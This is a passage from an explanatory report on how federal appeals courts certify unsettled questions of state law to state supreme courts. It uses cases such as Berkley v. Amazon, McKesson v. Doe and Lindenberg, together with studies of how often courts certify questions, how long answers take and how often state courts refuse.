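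Amazon asked for summary judgment, and Berkley asked the federal district judge to certify the question. In *Berkley Regional Insurance Company v. Shenzhenshi Yishengda Dianzi Youxian Gongsi*, the judge granted Amazon's request and refused Berkley's, predicting that Minnesota would not hold online marketplaces strictly liable when they fulfil orders for other sellers. Berkley appealed and asked again for certification, and the Eighth Circuit certified the question in April 2026.

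### What courts weigh

Stras wrote that courts have discretion over whether to certify, as the Supreme Court had held in *Lehman*. His first reason for certifying was the age of Minnesota's case law. The Minnesota Supreme Court had not decided a significant strict-liability case about a retailer since before the internet. Amazon opened its marketplace to other sellers in 2000 and began Fulfillment by Amazon in 2006, so the Eighth Circuit would have had to apply decades-old rules to a kind of sale that did not exist when the Minnesota court made them.

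He then turned to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Minnesota courts often consult and which belongs to the same series as the contracts volume that the Arizona justices used. It imposes strict liability on businesses engaged in "selling or otherwise distributing products". Amazon probably does not sell Yishda's batteries, since it never owns them. It is harder to tell whether Amazon distributes them. It does hand over products for people to use, but the *Restatement* defines distribution as a commercial transaction "other than a sale", and Amazon delivers a battery only after Yishda has sold it. A Minnesota statute gives certain protections to sellers, but it does not create strict liability or settle who is subject to it.

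Courts in other states had split. Louisiana's highest court, an appeals court in California, a trial court in New York and a federal judge in Wisconsin had held Amazon strictly liable for goods sold through the fulfilment service. The Texas Supreme Court had not, and neither had the Fourth Circuit when it applied Maryland law.

Disagreement among other states is weaker evidence that a state's law is unsettled than disagreement among its own courts. Minnesota could have a clear position of its own regardless of what Texas and Louisiana courts decided. The split counted for more in the battery case because Minnesota had little law of its own on the point.

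Courts also consider how much the answer matters to people outside the case. Stras noted that millions of Minnesotans buy goods online every year, and that the answer involves a choice of policy. In 1967 the Minnesota Supreme Court had stressed the need to protect consumers from the risks of mass production and complex marketing. In 1989 it refused to extend strict liability to companies that take over a manufacturer's business, partly because the burden could destroy some of them. Another question was whether any extension of the law should come from the courts or the legislature. A federal court can predict how Minnesota's justices would weigh these considerations, but it has no authority to make the choice for the state.

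Judges often mention recurrence together with importance, but the two are separate, since a question of little public interest can still come up often. The Eleventh Circuit, which now covers Florida, certified questions to the Florida Supreme Court in a dispute between a property developer, Swire, and its insurer, Zurich, over the cost of repairing structural defects in a condominium building. Zurich told the judges that the same clauses appeared in thousands of policies for Florida building projects. The judges gave this and the unclear state of Florida law as their reasons for asking.

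If cases of one kind keep ending up in federal court, the state's own courts may never get to settle the point. Stras thought the Amazon issue might escape state-court review, because sales of this kind cross state or national borders and the defendant can often remove the suit to federal court, as Amazon did here. He was right to say only "might", since his own list of decisions includes rulings from state courts in California, New York and Ohio. But no Minnesota court had reached the issue in the twenty years since Amazon began the service.

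A question is also easier to certify when the facts are clear. Nobody disputed what Yishda and Amazon had done, so the Minnesota court could answer yes or no without appearing to take sides on the evidence. The facts in Mainspring's case were not clear.

Finally, judges consider when a party asked for certification. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit refused a request first made after a loss in the district court, much as the Tenth Circuit had refused a late one in *Boyd Rosene*. Waiting wastes effort and gives a party two chances to win, since it can keep the judgment if the federal judge predicts in its favour and try the state's highest court if not. Berkley had asked while Amazon's motion for summary judgment was still pending, so this objection did not apply.

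A late request does not always fail. The defendants in *Lehman* first asked at the rehearing stage, and the Supreme Court still sent the case back. In the California life-insurance dispute, according to Horvitz & Levy, the possibility of asking came up only late in the oral argument. The rule against late requests makes sense as a way to stop parties from waiting to see whether they win before asking. It is less persuasive when the judges themselves need the answer, because their prediction will affect other people too.

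Stras acknowledged that certification takes time and burdens the parties, as the Supreme Court had noted in *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), but he hoped the thorough briefs already in the case would reduce the burden. He thought certification was worth the delay and burden because Minnesota's answer would bind future litigants as well as these two.

Neither Douglas nor Stras said how much weight each consideration should carry, or how many are enough, so two courts can reasonably disagree about whether to certify a question in the same case, as the district judge and the Eighth Circuit did here. This makes the list more useful for explaining a decision to certify than for predicting one.

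The question sent to Minnesota concerns any e-commerce company that lets an unrelated party sell a defective product through its website and provides fulfilment services for the sale. It mentions neither Amazon nor the "Amazon's Choice" label, so a plain yes or no would also apply to other marketplaces that store and ship goods for sellers. The Eighth Circuit invited the Minnesota justices to reword the question and paused its own proceedings.

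*Berkley Regional Insurance Company v. Amazon et al* (2026), a notice from the Retail Industry Leaders Association (RILA), records a brief dated 12 August in the Minnesota Supreme Court. In the brief, two retailers' groups argue that online marketplaces that offer fulfilment services should not be strictly liable for other companies' sales. So the parties and their supporters were arguing the question there less than four months after the Eighth Circuit sent it.

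### Circuits that ask readily and circuits that seldom ask

The federal appeals courts all have the same discretion to certify questions, but they use it differently. The Fifth Circuit was an early and willing user. All eight appeals-court decisions from 1963 to 1970 that Douglas listed as examples of certification came from that court, including the later stage of Clay's insurance case. He wrote that the Fifth Circuit was willing to certify partly because state courts had often rejected its interpretations of state law. It also had an opportunity to certify that most other circuits lacked, because its territory included Florida.

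That experience is a good reason to ask, though it could have been a reason not to if state courts had usually confirmed the predictions. Not all of the Fifth Circuit's judges share the enthusiasm for certification, and Stras cited a 2025 dissent in which one of them, Judge Oldham, stressed its drawbacks.

The Ninth Circuit asks California's highest court much less often. At the Lectern's *Another Ninth Circuit case that didn't quite make it to the California* (2026) counted three requests in the 31 months up to mid-August. It also described a case that nearly led to another request, in which an employee alleged that the Permanente Medical Group discriminated by refusing a religious exemption from a COVID-19 vaccine requirement. In July a divided panel revived a privacy claim under the California Constitution without asking the state's justices what that constitution protects.

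Three requests is few for a state of California's size, but the count does not show how many appeals in those months raised an unsettled question of California law, or how many of those questions would have decided a case. California also has a large body of appellate decisions, which may make its law easier to predict than a smaller state's.

In a petition to the US Supreme Court, the law firm Singleton Schreiber (2025) argued that lower courts, "especially the Ninth Circuit", had summarily refused to certify uncertain questions despite *Lehman*. Its clients, LaWanda Small and Michelle Moriarty, had both lost life-insurance cases in which the Ninth Circuit declined to certify the same question of state law. According to the petition, this also disposed of other pending appeals. The petition is the losing side's account, but summary refusals are a real problem because nobody can tell whether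 the judges found the law clear or thought certification would cause too much delay.

The main reasons for restraint in certifying questions are still the ones Rehnquist gave in 1974, the cost to the parties and the competence of federal judges. Another is that the Ninth Circuit decides some of these questions in unpublished memoranda, as the majority did in *Edleson* and the panel in the vaccine case did for the privacy claim. Memoranda do not bind later panels or district courts in the circuit, so a wrong prediction in one does less damage than in a published opinion. The judges in Mainspring's case gave the damage from a wrong published prediction as a reason to certify. The drawback of a memorandum is that the next traveller with a cancelled trip will have to litigate the same question again.

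### USAA's rates for officers and enlisted members

Less than a month after At the Lectern's count, the Ninth Circuit sent the California Supreme Court two more questions. *Ninth Circuit sends USAA rank-based rate case to California's top court* (Romero, 2026) reports that they arose from a class action against the USAA group, which insures members of the military and their families. One USAA company covers officers and enlisted members in pay grades E-7 and above. Another covers enlisted members in grades E-6 and below, and gives good drivers smaller discounts. The parties agree that the case affects nearly 200,000 California policyholders.

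Two California statutes conflict. One requires insurers under common ownership or control to sell a good driver a policy at the group's lowest rate. The other, passed later, lets insurers limit coverage to members of the military or segments of it. USAA argues that the later statute frees it from the lowest-rate rule. The enlisted policyholders argue that USAA may serve only the military but must still give every good driver its lowest price.

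No California court had ruled on how the two statutes fit together. According to Romero, federal judges had differed on the question, and the split was between the two district judges who handled the case in turn. The first refused to dismiss the suit at an early stage, and the second gave the insurers summary judgment in January 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025). Because the rulings came at different stages, they are not a perfect test of the same point. But both judges sat in California, so their disagreement is better evidence of unsettled law than an out-of-state judge's unfamiliarity with California law would be.

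The lowest-rate rule closed a loophole in Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988 to overhaul insurance rates. The Ninth Circuit also asked the justices to consider whether, if the later military statute does override the rule, the legislature had the power to change the voters' law in that way.

The other question concerns the filed-rate doctrine, which bars customers from suing over a rate that a regulator has approved. California's insurance department had approved USAA's rates. Consumer Watchdog's *Ninth Circuit Asks California Supreme Court to Decide Whether Insurers Can Hide* describes a direct conflict between two decisions of the state's appeals courts. Insurers rely on *MacKay v. Superior Court* to block claims for refunds, while *Fogel v. Farmers Group* rejected the doctrine in insurance cases. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group whose lawyers represent the policyholders,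 but EconoTimes' *California Supreme Court Takes Up USAA Military Auto Rate Dispute* (2026) also reports that the appeals courts have differed and the state's supreme court has not resolved the point. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the doctrine can protect an insurer from a challenge that is not about whether its rates are appropriate.

The California Supreme Court agreed on 10 November to answer both questions, two months after the Ninth Circuit sent them. EconoTimes notes that the court's answers will not by themselves establish that USAA broke the law or owes anyone a refund.

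A dispute over the same practice has also reached Massachusetts' highest court. Ferrarin (2026) reported on 29 October that the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and several neighbouring jurisdictions, had asked that court about a suit by service members who say USAA improperly used their pay grade when it issued car insurance policies. Each state's answer will cover only its own law, so USAA could lose in California and win in Massachusetts without either court having made a mistake.

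## How often federal courts ask, and how long the answer takes

The main recent evidence on how often federal appeals courts certify questions comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Cantone and Giffin (2020), in *Certification of Questions of State Law in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, examined the Ninth Circuit, the Third (Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands) and the Sixth (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee) from 2010 to 2018.

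The researchers counted 220 "certification events" in the nine years, with 97 in the Ninth Circuit, 63 in the Third and 60 in the Sixth. An event is an occasion when certification came up in a case, so the total includes requests that the judges refused as well as questions that they sent. The three courts together averaged about 24 events a year, while deciding thousands of appeals a year.

The circuits differed in how often an event ended with a certified question and in how long the steps took. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the Ninth Circuit had the highest rate and the Sixth the lowest, with the Third in between. But the summary wrongly describes the rates as the share of parties' motions that judges granted. The rates also count events in which judges raised the possibility themselves, and judges who do that are usually already inclined to ask. A circuit where this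 happens often will therefore have a high rate even if its judges often refuse parties who ask.

The Ninth Circuit's high rate is also compatible with its reputation for seldom asking California's highest court. It had more events than the other two circuits, but it covers more states and decides far more appeals. Certification probably came up in a smaller share of its cases, but led to a question more often when it did.

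The study cannot show how often federal courts certify a question when state law is unsettled, because it cannot count cases in which judges predicted the answer and nobody mentioned certification. It also cannot show whether the predictions were right, or whether the cases with certified questions would have ended sooner without certification. It leaves out the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover the states where certification first became common.

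The data end two years before *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), in which the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit that it should have asked Louisiana's highest court about Louisiana law. Above the Law's *Ninth Circuit Trends In Certifying State Law Questions* predicted that the ruling would increase the number of certified questions. That is plausible, but the newer counts are too incomplete to test it.

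Hart and Neureiter's review of the six Tenth Circuit states is the most useful of them. Between 2015 and 2025, Utah's supreme court accepted seventeen cases (it later withdrew from two), Colorado's and Oklahoma's fourteen each, Wyoming's eight, New Mexico's seven and Kansas's two. That is about one case per state per year. Most of the cases concerned insurance, or accidents and other civil wrongs.

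These figures count cases that the state courts accepted, while the Federal Judicial Center counted the times certification came up in the federal courts, so the two can't be compared directly.

One reason for the low numbers is that federal judges answer some unsettled questions of state law themselves. The Tenth Circuit has said that it will decide a question itself if it sees a reasonably clear and principled course. In *Armijo v. Ex Cam* (1988), it declined to ask whether New Mexico law let the victims of a shooting sue the gun's manufacturer, because decisions elsewhere showed a clear trend against such claims. In *Morris v. Giant Four Corners*, it asked the New Mexico Supreme Court whether a business that sells gasoline to a visibly drunk driver owes a duty to the people the driver injures, because there was little authority on the point anywhere and the answer mattered to the state's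 policy on drunk driving.

### What judges said in 1983

The Federal Judicial Center had studied the subject once before, at the request of the Ninth Circuit's judges. In *Certifying Questions of State Law*, Seron (1983) found forty-nine recent federal cases in which a state court had answered a certified question. Seron sent a questionnaire to the sixty-four judges who had sat on those cases, and forty-nine of the judges replied.

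Forty-one of them called the state court's answer extremely useful, and thirty-seven had a very positive view of certification in general. When asked about its main benefit, eighteen mentioned getting an authoritative statement of the law instead of a federal court's speculation. One judge ruled on a state statute that no court had interpreted, then learned that a district judge could certify a question. The judge withdrew the ruling and certified the question, and the state's supreme court reached the opposite conclusion.

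The judges were less positive about speed. Twenty-five of the forty-nine thought their cases had taken longer than they would have without certification, and seven of those said much longer. But only one judge had given the prospect of delay great weight when deciding whether to certify, while eighteen had given it some weight and nineteen little.

Twenty-nine judges gave great weight to the need to interpret a state statute that was new or that no court had interpreted, the most for any factor. Twenty-seven gave great weight to the "closeness" of the question of state law, the questionnaire's term. Seron took this to mean how well the question in the case fitted a question of state law. I suspect many of the judges took it to mean how evenly balanced the question was, which is the more usual legal sense and a more obvious reason to certify it.

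The survey is a weak basis for judging certification as a whole. It included only judges who had chosen to certify a question, or had sat with colleagues who did, and only cases in which the state court answered. Seron had no data on refusals. Twenty-six of the forty-nine cases came from the Fifth Circuit, which had more experience with certification than any other court.

### Where the time goes

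Seron also measured how long forty-eight of the cases took. The median time from filing to the certified question was about twenty-four months. The state court took about six more months to answer, and the federal court usually finished the case about three months after that. The median length of a whole case was 38.5 months.

By this measure, most of the delay comes before the question reaches the state court. Seron thought certification had little effect on that period, because any case has to go through its early stages. She also argued the six months overstated the delay, since the federal judges would have needed some time to research the question and answer it themselves.

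The first argument needs a qualification. Thirty-six of the forty-nine sampled cases were appeals, and Seron does not say whether she measured the time from the original lawsuit or from the appeal. Thirty-four of the judges said their court turned to certification only after oral argument. By then the parties had paid for full briefs and a hearing, and the judges had done much of the work needed to make a prediction. Asking earlier avoids some of that duplicated work, but until the facts are clear, it is harder to tell whether the answer will matter.

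The part of the delay that federal judges control is the time they take deciding to ask, and it burdens both parties. In Seron's survey, 32 of the 49 judges said their own court had suggested certification, so a party may have had little chance to prepare for it.

The parties then wait to learn whether the state court will take the question, which took ten weeks in Mainspring's case against its insurer and about two months in the California case about USAA's rates. This stage costs the parties little in legal fees, but if the state court refuses, they have waited without getting an answer. The wait is usually harder on a plaintiff who needs the money than on a defendant holding it.

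Once the state court accepts a question, the parties pay for new briefs and often for another hearing, and the state's judges take on work from a case that isn't theirs. Arizona's justices took six months to answer the question in Mainspring's case, including fifteen weeks after oral argument. The answer came a little over eight months after the Ninth Circuit asked.

Seron expected state courts to answer faster as they gained experience. The Arizona answer took longer than the median in her sample, although one case is weak evidence about the trend. Thirty-eight of the forty-eight answers in her sample arrived within a year, and the slowest took thirty months.

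Proceedings after the answer add the last part of the delay. Only twenty-one of the forty-nine judges reported that the answer had resolved the case. In the other cases something remained to decide, as in Mainspring's suit. It can take much longer for a court to discover that it asked the wrong question. In *Green v. American Tobacco* (1969), an early case Seron cites, the Fifth Circuit learned this seven years after the case had ended.

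Parties to other suits that raise the same question may also have to wait for the answer, but they then save the cost of arguing the point themselves. Judge John R. Brown of the Fifth Circuit believed that this saving more than made up for the delay. Some judges who commented in Seron's survey agreed, but she did not measure the time saved in other cases, which would be hard to do.

### McKesson v. Doe: the question about Louisiana law

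The case that the Supreme Court sent back in 2020 has now lasted ten years. In July 2016 DeRay Mckesson, a civil rights activist, took part in a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, after police officers shot and killed a black resident, Alton Sterling. The protesters occupied the highway in front of police headquarters. Someone threw a rock or a piece of concrete that hit a police officer, John Ford, in the face. Nobody has identified the person who threw it. According to the appeals court's account, quoted in *Court*, a report by the Baltimore television station WMAR, Ford lost teeth, injured his jaw and suffered a concussion that permanently damaged his vision. He later had to leave the police department and start a new career.

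Ford, at first using the name John Doe, sued Mckesson for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. He argued that Mckesson had organized and led the protest in a way that made violence foreseeable. He did not claim that Mckesson threw anything or told anyone else to.

The federal district judge dismissed the claim in 2017 as barred by the First Amendment, which protects speech and protest. In 2019 a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit revived it. According to Dorsey (2020), a law firm's summary of the later Supreme Court ruling, the panel first predicted that Louisiana law could make Mckesson liable, even though the state generally imposes no duty to protect people from crimes committed by others. It then held that the First Amendment did not prevent this. The full Fifth Circuit split eight to eight over the case, and the panel's decision stood (*SCOTUS Opinion*, a blog post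 on the ruling).

Mckesson asked the Supreme Court to decide the First Amendment question. On 2 November 2020 the justices threw out the Fifth Circuit's decision without deciding that question or hearing oral argument. According to SCOTUSblog's *Mckesson v. Doe*, they held that in the "unusual circumstances of this case" the lower court should have sought guidance from the Louisiana Supreme Court before ruling on such an uncertain area of state law. The vote was seven to one, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting without giving reasons. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not take part.

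### Why the First Amendment weighed in favour of asking

The Constitution mattered here because the First Amendment question would arise only if Louisiana law made a protest leader liable for a stranger's violence; otherwise, Ford would lose under state law. *When to Certify (from SCOTUS)*, on 600 Camp, a blog that follows the Fifth Circuit, quotes the justices' reasoning that certification would ensure that any conflict between state law and the First Amendment was "not purely hypothetical". They thought the novelty of Ford's claim made this more important.

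The same concern led Justice Frankfurter to point to Florida's unused procedure in Clay's insurance case, but the stakes were higher in Mckesson's. If a federal court gets an ordinary insurance dispute wrong, the state's highest court can later correct the mistake. A wrong prediction in Mckesson's case would also have produced an unnecessary ruling on the limits of protest that Louisiana's justices could not have corrected and that would have bound federal courts in Texas and Mississippi as well as Louisiana.

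The argument is weaker when the threat of liability itself discourages people from speaking, because postponing the constitutional question leaves protesters without an answer for longer. One judge in Seron's survey warned against certification that delays resolving a constitutional principle, citing the race cases of 1956 to 1965 in the southern states of the Fifth Circuit. The judge wrote that if those states had had certification procedures then, using them could have delayed the civil rights litigation.

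The justices had some reason to accept the risk in 2020. Ford's theory was new, and a negative answer from Louisiana would have ended the case in Mckesson's favour. The justices could not have known how much time a positive answer would add.

### The answer, and what followed

The Fifth Circuit took nearly eight months after the Supreme Court's order to send the question, and by then it had added another, as 600 Camp's *Long, winding road winds further* (2021) reports. On 25 June 2021 it asked whether Louisiana law recognizes a duty not to negligently bring about a crime by someone else. It also asked about the professional rescuer's doctrine, which limits claims by people such as police officers and firefighters for injuries from the ordinary dangers of their work. If either answer had favoured Mckesson, the claim would have failed.

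In March 2022 the Louisiana Supreme Court said that the duty existed and that the doctrine did not bar Ford's claim. Its answers authoritatively confirmed the Fifth Circuit's 2019 prediction about the duty, but they also returned the case to the constitutional question that the U.S. Supreme Court had put off.

In June 2023 a Fifth Circuit panel again let the claim go ahead. Mckesson went back to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in April 2024. According to the ACLU (2026), which represents him, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to say that *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) should guide any further proceedings against him. In that case the Court held that negligence was not enough to punish someone for making threats.

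The case returned to the district judge, who granted Mckesson summary judgment in 2024. The judge found no evidence that Mckesson had led the protest or caused Ford's injuries, and held that the First Amendment would protect him anyway. Louisiana's justices had answered based on the allegations in Ford's complaint, before either side had gathered evidence. On the district judge's view of the evidence, the duty the justices had recognized did not apply to Mckesson.

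The risk of asking early is that the answer may not end the case. If the Louisiana Supreme Court had said no, the parties would have avoided the cost of gathering evidence. Because it said yes, they had to find out whether the facts assumed in the question were true, and they still disagree about that.

On 19 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed again, by two votes to one. Judge Edith Jones found "ample evidence" that Mckesson had led the protest in breach of his duty of care (WBRZ, *Appeals court says again that ex-BRPD officer can sue Black Lives Matter*). Judge Carolyn Dineen King dissented, saying Ford had not come close to showing that Mckesson was responsible. She objected that the majority had based one inference on another about who led the protest and who threw the object (600 Camp, 2026).

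The full court refused to rehear the case on 30 July. Judge Don Willett and five colleagues dissented and urged the Supreme Court to take the case (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Judges' Cert. Petition in Deray Mckesson Black Lives Matter Protest*, 2026). Willett wrote that every obstacle from 2020 was gone, including the doubt about state law. He argued that the Constitution allows liability for another person's violence only if the defendant authorized, directed or ratified it, or intentionally incited it. Mckesson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case on 20 November.

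### What the ten years cost

Certification accounts for only part of the time. The table divides the case into stages, from the start of Ford's suit to Mckesson's latest petition.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's suit to the Supreme Court's order | November 2016 to November 2020 | 4 years |
| The order to the certified questions | November 2020 to June 2021 | nearly 8 months |
| The questions to Louisiana's answers | June 2021 to March 2022 | 9 months |
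| The answers to the Fifth Circuit's next ruling | March 2022 to June 2023 | about 15 months |
| That ruling to Mckesson's latest petition | June 2023 to November 2026 | about 3 years and 5 months |

The Louisiana Supreme Court took nine months to answer, which is longer than the median in Seron's sample but well within its range. Its answers came about seventeen months after the U.S. Supreme Court's 2020 order, and nearly half of that time passed before the Fifth Circuit sent the questions. The Fifth Circuit then took another fifteen months to act on the answers. The state court therefore accounted for less than half of the delay that followed the order.

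It is harder to say how much sooner the case would have ended without certification. If the Supreme Court had decided the First Amendment question in Mckesson's favour in 2020, the suit would probably have ended within months. If it had ruled for Ford, the parties would still have had to gather evidence and argue about who led the protest. The Court might also have declined to take the case, as it did in 2024, and Ford's claim would then have gone back to the district court more than two years earlier.

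Ford was injured in 2016 and has spent ten years trying to get his claim before a jury. In March, the Fifth Circuit's majority wrote that "eight years of pretrial litigation are enough" and that a jury should decide whether Mckesson is to blame for Ford's injuries.

Mckesson has won twice in the district court and is still a defendant. He says the threat of an expensive lawsuit could scare people away from protesting. He has an interest in saying so, but the point would hold even if his case were weak. Most people who organize a protest don't have the ACLU and a private law firm to represent them for ten years, and they would have to consider the cost of being sued even if they expected to win.

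## When the state court refuses to answer

The Louisiana Supreme Court did not have to answer the Fifth Circuit's questions in Mckesson's case. It had turned down an earlier request without explanation, and in *Blanchard v. Engine & Gas Compressor Services* (1980) the Fifth Circuit's judges called that a "cryptic, enigmatic response." Every state with a certification procedure lets its highest court decline to answer. Under the uniform act the court "may" answer, which, according to the official comment, lets it control its docket, the list of cases it has to decide.

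A refusal sends the case back to the federal court with the question still open. Nobody can appeal the refusal, and Arizona, Kentucky and Wyoming do not let the parties ask the state court to reconsider. Breland's *Avoiding Rejection* (2024), a Fordham Law Review study, found that no state requires its judges to give reasons for refusing.

### Grounds for refusal

State judges first check the conditions that the federal court has already applied, and may apply them more strictly. Wyoming's supreme court held in 1976 that it would answer only if the trial court would have nothing left to do but apply the answer and enter judgment. Mainspring's question about fortuity would have failed that test, because the insurer could still rely on its exclusions. In *Volvo Cars v. Ricci* (2006), Nevada's supreme court refused to say whether a jury could hear evidence of government and industry safety standards.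 The trial had not yet taken place, so the effect of an answer on the result was "speculative".

Courts also refuse when the facts are undeveloped, because they cannot hold a trial to establish them. In *Mack v. Williams* (2022), a woman sued Nevada prison officials who had strip-searched her when she came to visit a prisoner. A federal judge asked the Nevada Supreme Court whether she could sue under the due process clause of the state constitution. The court answered other questions in the case but not this one, because the judge's order did not identify the liberty she had lost or what was wrong with the procedure.

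Sometimes a state court refuses because one of its own cases already raises the same issue. In March 2014, federal judges sent Nevada's supreme court seven requests that closely matched a pending appeal, *SFR Investments Pool 1 v. U.S. Bank*. The court decided the appeal in September and refused all seven requests in December, pointing the judges to that decision. Breland calls such refusals denials "in name only", since the federal courts got their answer.

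A court may instead refuse because it thinks the law is already clear. In *Dunn v. Ethicon* (2005), Ohio's supreme court refused a question because the law was "settled in Ohio", but it did not name the decision that had settled it. In *Palmore v. First Unum* (2002), Alabama's supreme court accepted a question, then refused to answer it after concluding that the answer depended on a federal statute, on which its opinion would not bind a federal court.

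Overwork is the hardest reason for refusing a question to find evidence for. Breland sorted the courts' stated reasons into five groups, none of which concerns workload, although the uniform act justifies the power to refuse as a means of docket control. At the Federalist Society's 2024 panel *Certification of State-Law Questions by Federal Courts*, Benjamin Beaton, a federal trial judge in Kentucky, noted that the state's supreme court must hear a very large number of appeals. A court in that position might well refuse a question without saying why.

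### Refusals in Ohio, Nevada and Alabama

Breland searched a legal database for refusals and chose the three states whose highest courts had refused most often since 2000. She then filled in the record from those courts' dockets. Between January 2000 and June 2023 the three courts dealt with 240 requests from federal courts and refused 89 of them in whole or in part.

| | Ohio | Nevada | Alabama |
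|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 84 | 77 | 79 |
| Refused entirely | 26 (31%) | 20 (26%) | 23 (29%) |
| Refused in part | 6 (7%) | 9 (12%) | 5 (6%) |
| Entire refusals that the court explained | 4 of 26 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 23 |

Breland picked these states for their refusals, so their rates do not represent the country. Cantone and Giffin found that state courts refused about 10 per cent of the questions that the Third and Ninth Circuits sent between 2010 and 2018, and 30 per cent of those from the Sixth Circuit. Jennifer Perkins, an Arizona appeals judge who moderated the 2024 panel, could find no refusal by her state's supreme court since 2012.

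Breland may also have missed a state. Justice Sarah Campbell of the Tennessee Supreme Court told the panel that her court had accepted 41 of 69 requests since 1999. She called this about 80 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, lower than the share accepted in full by any of Breland's three courts. The comparison is rough because federal courts may have withdrawn some of the other 28 requests.

Nevada's refusal rate needs a correction in the other direction, because 11 of its 29 refusals came from the seven requests of 2014 and a similar group of four in 2017. Leaving those out would lower the rate from 38 per cent to about 27 per cent.

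Refusal rates differ somewhat by the type of federal court that asks, but not in the same direction in every state. Nevada's justices refused, at least in part, 20 of 41 requests from federal district courts but only 2 of 18 from federal appeals courts. The pattern in Ohio was similar but weaker. Alabama's justices instead refused appeals courts more often, turning down 9 of their 21 requests and 17 of 52 from district courts. The subject of the question doesn't reliably predict refusal. Ohio refused more than half of its insurance questions and Alabama about an eighth, while on property law Alabama refused four of six and Ohio two of twelve.

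Some refusals took longer than most answers. Seron found a median of about six months for an answer. In *Guinn v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp.*, the Nevada court took just over two years to refuse three questions. In *Nalder v. United Automobile Insurance*, it took more than three years to refuse one, including the last nine months, after its own decision in another case had settled the point. Breland gives dates for individual cases, not an average, and the slow ones probably stand out because the court was holding them for another decision.

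Refusals also discourage federal courts from asking. Michigan's supreme court refused 57 per cent of the questions that the Sixth Circuit sent between 1976 and 1994, and 69 per cent of those from federal district judges in the state. In *Knox v. Eli Lilly* (1979), the Sixth Circuit complained that if state courts refused its requests, the procedure was "worse than useless". In 2001 a federal judge in Michigan declined to ask because the state court was unlikely to accept the question and waiting for an answer would delay the trial.

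### Lindenberg and the cap on punitive damages

Breland's main example of the harm a refusal can do comes from Tennessee. Tamarin Lindenberg and her co-plaintiffs sued Jackson National Life for breaking a life insurance contract in bad faith. A federal jury awarded them $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. A 2011 Tennessee statute caps such awards at twice the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater, so the limit in this case was $700,000. The plaintiffs argued that the cap violated the Tennessee Constitution, partly because it interfered with the right to a jury trial.

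No Tennessee decision controlled the issue, so late in 2015 the federal district judge asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the cap was constitutional. By April 2016 outside groups were arguing the merits there, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2016) records a coalition's brief defending the cap. On 23 June, after keeping the case for seven months, the court refused to answer, calling the case "an unsuitable venue" for doing so.

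The justices declined because nobody had asked them whether Tennessee law allowed punitive damages at all for this kind of claim. If it did not, the cap would make no difference, and Tennessee's rule covers only questions that determine the case. According to a passage quoted on the legal blog network LexBlog, the justices thought it "imprudent" to rule on the cap with that question open. They added that the Sixth Circuit could send them both questions on appeal, and that their order did not suggest "any predisposition" about such a request.

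The reason was consistent with how the court handled a case of its own. *Tennessee Supreme Court Rejects Constitutionality Ruling on Damages Cap* (Insurance Journal, 2015) reports that in December 2015 the court set aside a state trial judge's ruling against a companion cap on noneconomic damages (compensation for harms such as pain). No jury in that case had yet awarded more than the cap allowed. But the gap in the federal judge's request was there from the start, and it is hard to see why the court needed seven months to point it out.

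The case went back to the federal judge at the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee. His *Order on Defendant's Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* upheld the cap and set the punitive damages at $700,000. On appeal, the state, which had joined the case to defend its statute, asked the Sixth Circuit in a footnote to certify the question. Campbell recalled that nobody objected when the judges raised the idea at oral argument.

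In *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Co.* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit did not certify the question. Two of the three judges predicted that the Tennessee Supreme Court would hold that the cap violated the right to a jury trial under the Tennessee Constitution. Judge Joan Larsen dissented on that point and said the panel should have asked the Tennessee court. The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2019.

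Three months later the Tennessee Supreme Court took up the companion cap on noneconomic damages. A jury had awarded Jodi McClay $930,000 in such damages, $180,000 above the limit, and another federal district judge had certified three questions about whether the limit was constitutional. In *McClay v. Airport Management Services* (2020), the Tennessee court upheld it. The ruling did not cover punitive damages, but the court called the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Lindenberg* "unpersuasive" in a footnote, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *Reflections on McClay Part I*.

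That footnote is dicta, a comment on a matter the court did not have to decide. Washington Legal Foundation's *A Victory for Civil Justice Reform* (2020) welcomes the footnote but acknowledges this. The Tennessee Supreme Court was also divided, and one dissent argued that the majority had departed from a 2017 decision confirming that juries decide the amount of damages. The Sixth Circuit's view of the jury right therefore had support among Tennessee's justices, though not from a majority.

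The court's later decisions make it less likely that the Sixth Circuit guessed correctly. A jury awarded a couple $4.5 million because part of a surgical device stayed in the wife's body for eight years. In 2021 the justices limited the total to $750,000 and treated *McClay* as having settled that the cap on noneconomic damages is constitutional, according to The Chattanoogan's *Tennessee Supreme Court Hold Statutory Cap On Noneconomic Damages Limits Recovery* (2021). They could still treat punitive damages differently, since those serve another purpose, but nothing they have written suggests they would.

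Tennessee's state courts still apply the punitive cap, while Campbell said in 2024 that federal district courts in the Sixth Circuit were still following *Lindenberg*. *Tennessee Punitive Damages Cap*, a guide for lawyers from the company Tavrn, describes the same split. The Tennessee Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the punitive cap as of 2026. With a verdict like the Lindenbergs', a plaintiff would keep $3 million in a federal court in Tennessee but $700,000 in a state court, the kind of difference *Erie* was supposed to end.

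Beaton thought federal judges were partly to blame for the split lasting. He thought they had room to revisit a federal prediction after the state's highest court had criticized it, and he did not know why district judges in his circuit had not done so. They may be reluctant because *Lindenberg* decided the exact point, while the footnote in *McClay* decided nothing about punitive damages.

### What the asking court can infer, and what it can do

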